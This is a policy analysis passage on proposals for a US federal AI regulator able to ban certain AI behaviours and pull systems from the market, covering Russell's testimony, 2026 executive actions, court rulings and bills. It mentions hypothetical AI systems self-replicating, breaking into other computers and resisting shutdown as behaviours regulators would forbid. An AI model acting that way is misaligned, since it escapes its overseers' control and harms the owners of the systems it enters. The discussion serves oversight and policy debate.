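# A federal AI regulator with the power to remove systems from the market for prohibited behaviour

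## The proposal and the powers that federal bodies have now

The United States has no federal agency whose main task is to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one to the Senate in July 2023 as part of a larger design. The regulator would write and enforce rules, including a list of behaviours that no AI system may show, no matter who asks for them. Developers would have to demonstrate before release that their systems comply, and the regulator would remove any system that broke the rules from the market. Russell predicted that such rules would lead developers to do more research on making AI predictable and controllable. Members of Congress have since written parts of this proposal into bills, but none of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

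### Russell's argument

Russell testified on 25 July 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. All three had signed a public statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

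The case for regulation starts from other industries. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) argues that in nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and even sandwiches, providers must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell it. "If that's not possible, so be it." On this view, a developer's inability to prove safety is a reason to hold the product back, not to relax the test. The generalisation is rather loose. An airliner design needs a government certificate before it carries passengers, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no inspector approves each sandwich before it is sold. All these industries do have enforceable standards and hold providers responsible for meeting them.

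Russell described the difficulty of applying the principle to AI. Nobody can yet write a criterion that prohibits only the systems that pose an existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity, or identify the earlier systems whose further development would lead there. Nor can a regulator require a standard design with known safety properties, as regulators do for nuclear power plants. The cause is how developers build current AI. Engineers designed and understood the parts of older systems. A present-day language model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which training sets through a vast number of small corrections. Engineers can look at every number and still be unable to explain what the network does. Developers can then improve its behaviour with methods such as further training on people's rankings of its answers, but these methods, which Russell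 called "highly porous", make bad outputs rarer without eliminating them.

The argument depends on his claim that, even without a definition of a safe system, a legislator can name and forbid some things that an unsafe one does. Meeting these basic requirements is necessary for safety, but a system could meet all of them and still do harm. His examples of unacceptable behaviour include self-replication and breaking into other computer systems. He also wanted the law to require a working off-switch that reaches every copy of the system, and to require the provider to use it on detecting behaviour such as self-replication.

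Russell proposed that a system that shows unacceptable behaviour should leave the market immediately, possibly with fines for the provider. He contrasted this with a pledge that leading AI companies had made four days before the hearing. The pledge listed kinds of unacceptable behaviour but committed the companies only to "give significant attention" to them. To run the scheme, he wanted licences for providers, a register of systems and possibly of large training runs, and a new agency with delegated power to make rules, since Congress cannot pass a bill each time the technology changes. He concluded that such rules would ensure that developers do more research on predictability and control, and would bring the long-term goal of provably safe AI nearer.

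Withdrawing a system after release requires proof of only one incident, whereas a demonstration before release requires grounds for believing that the system will not do something in situations nobody has tried. Russell's own account of how little engineers understand these networks suggests that they cannot supply those grounds. A strict reading of the pre-market duty would keep every current language model off the market, while a lenient one would require only that a system pass a set of tests. Russell did not choose between them. He also left open who would issue a withdrawal order and what a provider would have to show to get a system back on sale. His prediction about research is a forecast of how companies would respond to a rule, and he offered no evidence for it in his testimony beyond the obvious incentive.

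### Frontier models and the market

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and look for flaws in software without separate training for each task. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples from the summer of 2026. Most bills identify these models by the computing power used to train them, which the developer knows before anyone has tested the model.

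A frontier model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Customers can access a model in different ways, and the meaning of "on the market" differs for each.

With a hosted service, such as a chatbot on a website, the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can take the model off the market for everybody at once. Other companies buy access through a programming interface, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Their customers may never learn which model produced the answers. The developer can cut off this access too, but every product built on the model would then lose a working part, so a removal order would harm firms that had broken no rule. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights themselves, and anyone can download, run and share them. Withdrawing the official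 download stops new copies from that source but leaves existing copies running. In 2023, Russell called policing the spread of software essentially impossible and cited the growing number of open models as a reason to act quickly.

A developer may also release a model to selected customers before general sale. Anthropic released its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and expanded access to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Whether a product with 200 selected customers is on the market depends on how a statute defines the term. A rule that takes effect at the point of sale would miss a model that only the developer's own staff use. Russell's phrase "deployed or sold" is wider than "market", though he did not define deployment either.

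### What federal bodies can order

Several federal powers already bind AI companies. None of them rests on a list of things that an AI system must not do.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has the broadest powers of the existing federal bodies. Its founding statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy, and the Commission can demand documents, go to court and order a company to stop a practice. It can already pursue a developer that lies to customers about a product's safety. A case over a model that copied itself to another server would be harder, because the Commission would have to show that the company had misled people, or that its practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury which they could not reasonably avoid and which no benefit outweighed. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026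 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions in an investigation, but the investigation itself does not restrict what they sell.

Export controls are more binding. The Department of Commerce decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad and to whom, and a company that ships without a required licence breaks the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how actively the department used this power in a single month. On 16 November it issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. A week later it added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, the register of companies that face special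 export restrictions. The department had also approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. It based each of these decisions on who would get the computing power, not on how the models run on it would behave.

Criminal law reaches people who misuse AI. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted hacking and fraud under existing statutes, including the use of AI agents to access data illegally, as National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate such cases. Under its founding memorandum, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises, the task force is also to advise on legislation that promotes innovation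 "without burdensome regulation". These rules cover prohibited uses, and they fit badly where a model breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, because the main hacking offences require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally.

Agencies that oversee particular products can go further within their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration can order recalls of dangerous medical devices, and the road-safety regulator can order recalls of defective cars, whether or not the fault is in AI software. No statute gives an agency comparable power over a general-purpose model that behaves badly. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is relevant to how much the government can do without such a statute.

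### What companies do by agreement

The closest federal equivalent to the testing before release that Russell proposes is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Department of Commerce, has agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says that the evaluations focus on national security, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and that the arrangement dates from the Biden administration. CAISI can tell a developer what it found but has no power to make the developer fix the problem or delay the launch.

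Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a procedure for giving the government early access to models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency 60 days to design the framework. Officials first develop a classified test of a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, though Mondaq notes that the order provides no criteria for choosing them. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers may ask during development whether a model is likely to qualify,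 and that the access comes with protections for trade secrets and security.

A president's order binds the agencies under him, so officials had to design the framework, but no company has to join it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the window is at most 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. National Law Review's summary says the order prohibits mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* makes the narrower claim that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. Under either reading, Congress could still impose any of these requirements by statute.

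The framework may not be fully voluntary in practice. TechTarget suggests that participation could become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The government has already shown that it can hurt a developer it is at odds with. Shortly before the Mythos preview, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who fears that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Such pressure can change a company's behaviour without any published rule, and officials can just as easily use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

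On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company undertakes to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of these steps. The companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clause that comes close to Russell's list. But the accord sets no consequence for a breach. It also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can pick its own, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories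 did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might face an FTC complaint for deception, which is probably the closest the accord comes to having legal force.

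Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Its other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force is a coordinating task force, not a regulator. Trump's announcement gave no indication of its authority, and nothing the government had released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, and it is also to examine how companies report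 hacks and other AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, they end in early February 2027. Clayton has said the group will consider what Congress could do, and he pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

### Congress after the November elections

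Congress had enacted no general AI safety law by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models, was still being redrafted in November, and its Democratic author was considering whether to go ahead without her Republican partner, according to Lau and colleagues. That month, House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to help write AI bills.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump keeps his veto, and Democrats alone lack the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override it. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that he called his veto "total" in an interview after the vote.

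## Arguments for and against a dedicated regulator

Congress could give the powers Russell described to existing bodies, such as the FTC or CAISI, or it could create a dedicated regulator, a federal body whose main task is to make and enforce rules for AI. Supporters of a dedicated regulator argue that no federal body now has both the knowledge and the authority for the job. Opponents expect a new agency to shield the largest companies from competition and delay useful products, and they doubt that it could hire enough people who understand AI. Both sides must also account for a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that probably lets the president dismiss the heads of any such agency at will.

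### Russell's four reasons

In his written testimony, Russell argued that an agency would bring AI expertise into government, make rules faster than Congress can, and let the United States take part effectively in international talks. He added that if AI grows as predicted, the country will have to create an agency eventually, so it may as well start now.

The government has gained expertise since 2023 without creating a regulator, mainly through CAISI's testing, but CAISI lacks authority over developers. The need for expertise is therefore a better argument for giving legal powers to an existing expert body than for creating a new one.

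On speed, Russell cited the European Union, which had not considered large language models when drafting its AI Act and had to add a whole new section when ChatGPT appeared. American experience since then supports him. Congress passed no general AI safety law in the three years after the hearing, whereas the Department of Commerce used powers Congress had already delegated to issue an interim rule in November 2026 to close the loophole over rented chips. But export-control rules are exempt from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider public comments, and ordinary rule-making is slow. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. At that pace an AI agency would finish a rule long after developers had replaced the models that prompted it. Congress could shorten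 the procedure in the founding statute, but the public and the companies would then have less say.

Russell feared that the United States would struggle in global negotiations if several agencies and committees shared responsibility for AI. The president's policy has probably mattered more than the number of agencies. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, and reorganising the government would not have changed that. A few months later the Department of Commerce assigned CAISI to represent American interests abroad, so one office can already speak for the country on technical questions. But a regulator would let American negotiators offer to match foreign rules with binding ones at home, which they cannot do now.

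At the hearing, Russell predicted that AI would come to produce most of the country's economic output, and he thought it absurd that such a technology should have no overall regulator. But a technology can be important to the whole economy without needing a single regulator. Almost every American factory and home uses electricity, yet the federal commission that oversees power markets does not check whether appliances are safe. Software also spread through the whole economy without a software agency. There is some pressure for a central AI body, since even an administration opposed to regulation set up the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy, but that does not mean the body must have the powers Russell proposed.

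### Blumenthal, Altman and Amodei

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records Blumenthal's proposal for an agency that, besides writing rules, would license companies engaged in high-risk development, test their models or oversee independent testers, and fund research into countermeasures against systems that resist being switched off. He wanted Congress to act sooner than it had on social media. As a former state attorney general, he had seen many consumers ignore product recalls, and he concluded that a recall power needs "a cop on the beat". Ignored recalls matter less for a hosted model, because the developer can switch it off for everyone, but they remain a problem for copies that people have downloaded.

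Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had made a similar proposal to the same subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said he would form an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of any company that failed to meet safety standards.

Amodei cared more about tests and deadlines than about which body was in charge. He told the senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, some run by third parties and by the government's national security experts. He was "agnostic" between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones (the Press Herald's example is the FTC). He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026 because he expected that around then AI systems would start helping far more people carry out biological attacks. By December 2026 Congress had chosen neither a new agency nor wider powers for existing ones.

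Later proposals put less weight on a new agency. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework with an independent oversight body that would issue licences, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would instead place compulsory testing in the Department of Energy. Altman changed his position most, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the *New York Times* for a national transparency standard, under which developers would publish how they test for serious risks. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026, but a company can support turning the accord's steps into law and still oppose a licensing requirement.

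### Capture by the largest companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares and admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and deregulation in 1978.

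Altman's request for licences drew suspicion on these grounds, since OpenAI could easily afford a process that might stop a start-up. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley worried about how few companies controlled the technology, and pointed out that Google reportedly held at least 10 percent of Anthropic and Microsoft nearly 49 percent of OpenAI. Blumenthal accepted that agencies often "become captive" and proposed letting individuals sue AI companies, so that enforcement would not depend on the agency alone. Such lawsuits would help people defamed by a chatbot, defamation being one of the behaviours Russell wanted to forbid, but would do little about a model that copied itself to another server, because no particular person would have suffered a harm to sue over.

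Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see concentration as a safety problem too. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), they argue that training costs will keep falling, so a licence will not keep capable models away from people who ignore the law. They also argue that licensing would leave the economy dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one would affect every product built on it. They would rather strengthen defences where attackers do damage, for instance by fixing vulnerable software and improving filters for malicious email. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this into a general policy of resilience, in which society prepares to absorb misuse and accidents instead of restricting who has the technology.

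Supporters of regulation can fairly answer some of these objections. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, even without a licensing requirement. Bengio told the senators that this made the problem tractable, because the government had only a handful of developers to deal with. Industry can also exert influence without an agency, since the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Resilience takes years to build, and a model that breaks into other computers without being told to may do so before anyone has fixed them.

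Whether Russell's scheme would favour established firms depends on which part of it is being considered. A licence requirement limits who may enter the market, and established firms gain if licences are hard to get. A ban on a behaviour applies to every seller equally and by itself gives OpenAI no obvious advantage over a newcomer. But the agency must also decide how companies prove compliance, and if the proof takes a large legal department, the ban would restrict entry almost as much as a licence.

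### Whether existing agencies could do the job

Many harms from AI arise in a particular use, such as reading a scan, refusing a loan or steering a car. The agencies that oversee medical devices, lending and road safety already know those fields. A general AI regulator would know less about each of them, and companies might have to satisfy two regulators with different demands.

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, made an early case for a specialist body in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that courts would struggle to assign responsibility for complex algorithms, because their harms are hard to foresee and to trace to anyone's decision. His proposed agency would sort algorithms by complexity and danger. Most would face light duties such as disclosure, while the most dangerous would need approval before sale, as new drugs do. Tutt also preferred one federal agency to a mix of state laws and sector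 rules, since similar algorithms appear in many industries and one set of experts could study them together.

General-purpose models have strengthened his argument. If a language model breaks into a computer while doing somebody's accounts, the failure doesn't belong to any one sector. When the hearing discussed false information, Russell described dozens of coalitions that were each drafting their own labelling standards. Blumenthal drew a similar conclusion from this, and wanted a single body to set and enforce the standards.

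Russell also doubted that existing agencies enforce the laws they have. His example was the federal Do Not Call registry, which he estimated companies violate hundreds of billions of times a year, or possibly a trillion. That is surely too high, since YouMail, a company that blocks and counts automated calls, estimated that there were about 55 billion in 2023, many of them legal. Violations are common, but the example also weakens the case for a new agency, which could just as easily end up with rules it cannot enforce.

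Sector agencies can keep handling prohibited uses in their own fields, where a dedicated regulator would add little. The gap in oversight is the behaviour of general-purpose models, whatever they are used for. Congress could fill it by creating a new agency or giving an existing one new powers, but that choice probably matters less than whether the agency has staff who can test a model.

### Staff, money and computing power

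Russell himself told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no government agency could match the resources going into AI. He had seen figures of about $10 billion a month for start-ups trying to build human-level AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds research across the sciences.

His answer was to make the companies do the work. If the regulator can take a system off the market until its developer shows that the violation will never recur, the developer has to find out how the system works. Other regulators already operate like this. Drug manufacturers pay for the clinical trials of new drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the results, which costs the agency far less than running the trials itself.

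The agency would still need staff who can tell good evidence from bad. Amodei warned that without reliable ways to measure risk, regulation would become "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal mentioned a company that had used graduate students to test for biological dangers, while Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts for months. Both companies could report that they had tested their models. Amodei agreed that testers should need qualifications, but thought it more important that the agency could replace a test once researchers found that it missed something.

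Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An agency with too few engineers may have to delegate in the same way.

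In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues examined whether the government had the technical means and the institutions to carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They were discouraging about licensing, because a licensing body needs an agreed standard of safety and officials who can apply it, and AI had neither. They also warned that a rule can work against its own purpose, as when a licence meant to protect the public leaves it with fewer suppliers. The objection about standards applies less to Russell's list than to a general test of safety, because it is easier to determine whether a model copied itself than whether it is safe. It still applies to his demand for proof before release.

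The same doubt came up in June 2026 over the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that would give CAISI a statutory basis and have licensed private auditors check the largest developers. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill's duties would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Congress could pay for staff by charging developers fees, as it does for drug review and nuclear licensing. Fees give an agency money that does not compete with other public spending, but they tie its budget to the companies it oversees.

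### Small developers and open research

Russell thought that licensing and registration need not be a heavy burden. He pointed out that about 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States each year, even though each needs about ten permits and trained staff. The comparison is weak because restaurant owners know in advance what the health inspector will look for and can fix problems quickly. Developers who have to prove how a language model will behave may not know how to do it, however much they spend.

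European privacy law gives a better idea of the risk. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps available on the Google Play store left after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps entering fell by about half. Some of the apps that left may have earned money by abusing people's data, so their disappearance was partly what the law intended, but the fall in new apps is harder to defend.

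Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller firms. The Great American AI Act would cover only frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. NetChoice, a technology trade group, still objected that the bill's audits could put trade secrets at risk, although companies of that size can afford lawyers to protect them. A more serious weakness of a revenue threshold is that a model's behaviour does not depend on its developer's revenue. Bengio explained at the hearing that anyone can adapt a published model to a new purpose very cheaply, even if it cost $100 million to train.

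People who otherwise agree about regulation disagree about open research. Narayanan and Kapoor value open models because outsiders can study them and no single company controls them. Bengio told the senators he had supported open software throughout his career and that only a tiny minority of it was dangerous. He still wanted the government to define dangerous systems and have developers evaluate models before publishing them. He also proposed ethics boards for universities, like those in medicine. Amodei thought small and medium-sized open models did more good than harm but worried about future ones. On this view, a regulator could leave most academic work alone if it set its threshold by capability and kept updating it as the technology changed, which again requires people who can measure capability.

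### Delay: the evidence from drugs and nuclear power

Requiring approval before sale delays useful products as well as harmful ones, and the people harmed by the delay cannot be identified. Economists call this delay in pharmaceuticals the drug lag. In 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the change to about 16 after it. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones.

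Other causes probably contributed, because drug research also became less productive in Britain in the same years, though the decline was smaller. Approval also prevented harm when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held back thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

Later evidence suggests that an agency's budget accounts for some of the delay. From 1992 the FDA charged manufacturers fees and used the money to hire reviewers, and approvals became faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. Even on extreme assumptions, drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of about 56,000 life-years. These figures support the critics' claim that delay kills people, and the faster approvals show that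 Congress can shorten the delay by funding more staff.

Critics of a dedicated regulator also often cite nuclear power as a warning. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million labour hours preparing its application for design approval, which ran to about 12,000 pages. Russell instead used the industry as a model. He told the senators that regulators had once accepted one major core accident every 10,000 years, then one every million years, and now one every ten million, and he called this progress. Critics would ask how much the last tenfold improvement cost, and how many people died from the smoke of coal plants that ran because reactors were too expensive.

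Regulation explains only part of the expense of building nuclear plants. Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), traced more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. Both safety rules and poor management add to those soft costs.

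In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell ask whether the drug approval model suits frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum of experiments and the government then decides, partly on the results, whether to license the product. This suits drugs because a pill is a fixed product, the harms are of a familiar kind, and one manufacturer is responsible. An AI model is harder to define as a product because developers keep updating it and customers build it into other systems. Nobody can assign a probability to some of the possible harms, and harms may spread from one system to another. Several companies may also share responsibility for the final product. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation for AI, but they expect that regulators would need to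 learn from lighter rules and better tests before they could run it well.

Russell denied that there was any real conflict between safety and innovation, because a system that harms people is "simply not good AI". This argument holds for harmful systems, but it does not apply to a harmless system that waits eighteen months for a decision, and frontier models go out of date much faster than drugs. Nearly all of this delay comes from the pre-market duty, because market removal affects only systems that have already broken a rule.

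### How much Congress may delegate

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but courts let Congress hand rule-making to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This limit, called the nondelegation doctrine, is weak in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the latest major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Four justices signalled in 2019 that they might revive the doctrine, but in June 2025 the Court voted six to three to uphold a statute that lets the Federal Communications Commission collect money from telephone companies to subsidise service. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025), also found that the commission had not unlawfully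 given its own power to a private company. That finding matters for bills that rely on licensed private auditors.

An AI statute could still be vulnerable if it did little more than tell the agency to keep AI safe. The Yale Journal on Regulation highlights Justice Brett Kavanaugh's point that an agency may have less discretion where its power is broader, and a mandate over all general-purpose AI would be very broad. Under a separate rule, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Removing a leading model used by millions of people might well be such a decision. Both rules favour a statute that names the forbidden behaviours, states that the agency may order market removal, and gives criteria for adding to the list.

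### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, though *Chevron's Legacy* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) explains that they still owe "due respect" to an agency's view where it rests on factual expertise.

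When the Court heard the companion case, Kagan asked what would happen if Congress passed a sweeping AI bill full of delegations to agencies, according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron’s absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*. The Institute for Law & AI had warned before the ruling that AI governance could suffer more than other fields. The usual reasons for deference are that agencies know more than judges and can react faster than Congress, and both are especially strong for a technology that changes this quickly. However, *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, defends the ruling and notes that the Supreme Court had not relied on *Chevron* since 2016 anyway.

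If Congress forbade "self-replication" without defining it, a judge would have to decide whether the ban covered a model that started a second copy of itself to finish a user's task sooner, and judges in different parts of the country might disagree. Congress can avoid this by directing the agency in the statute to define the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* confirms that where a statute delegates a policy choice, courts will continue to ask only whether the agency's choice was arbitrary. *Loper Bright* therefore makes careful drafting more important but does not prevent Congress from creating a strong regulator.

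### Independence from the president

Many proposals for an AI agency assumed it would be independent, with several commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct. The FTC had this structure from 1914. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

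On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on. It counted making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court as executive power, and a dedicated AI regulator would do all three.

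The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) lists other agencies whose removal protections are in doubt according to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, two likely models for an AI agency. The Federal Reserve may be the one clear exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Law Review article considers the constitutional question still open. A new AI agency could not claim such a tradition on either reading.

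Without an independent agency, a president who dislikes regulation can appoint a head who enforces nothing, and courts have rarely reviewed an agency's decision not to act since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). A president in conflict with a developer could also press the agency to remove that developer's model. The danger is not remote, since Trump's administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The majority in *Slaughter* saw presidential control as an advantage because voters know whom to blame. Supporters of an agency can add that a president who misused the power to remove models would have to defend the order in court, whereas informal pressure gives a company much less to challenge.

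The ruling may also weaken the agency's staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was broad enough to raise doubts about the rules that protect ordinary civil servants from political dismissal, though other precedents still support those rules. An engineer who can earn far more at an AI company has less reason to join the government if she could lose the job when the president changes.

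Congress can still limit presidential control of the agency in some ways. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum of commissioners before the agency can act, or a supermajority vote that includes at least one member of the minority party. These rules would make it harder for a president to use the agency against a company he disliked. They would also make it harder to take a dangerous system off the market quickly, since one absent or obstructive commissioner could delay the order.

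## How bills in Congress would build the regulator

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed four main ways of organising federal control over frontier models. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework in which an independent body would license developers. Two years later, they proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have a Commerce Department official oversee licensed private assessors. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists. Only the 2023 framework would make a government licence an ordinary condition of doing business, and Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced it as a bill.

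| Proposal | Where the body sits | Who heads it | Developers covered | Approval before release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | New independent oversight body | Not specified | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses | Licence for the developer, which must test models before release | No pre-emption; state attorneys general might share enforcement |
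| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy | Secretary of Energy | Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10²⁶ training operations | No; developers must join a testing programme, but there is no pass mark | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (2026) | Department of Commerce | Under Secretary for AI Security, chosen by the Secretary | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above set levels of revenue and spending | No; regular audits of the largest developers | Overrides state duties in three areas |
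| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Federal agency that does not yet exist | – | Developers of advanced AI | Superintelligence banned; other advanced development paused until the agency exists | – |

A dash marks a point on which the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the bill gives no details.

### From licences to a testing programme

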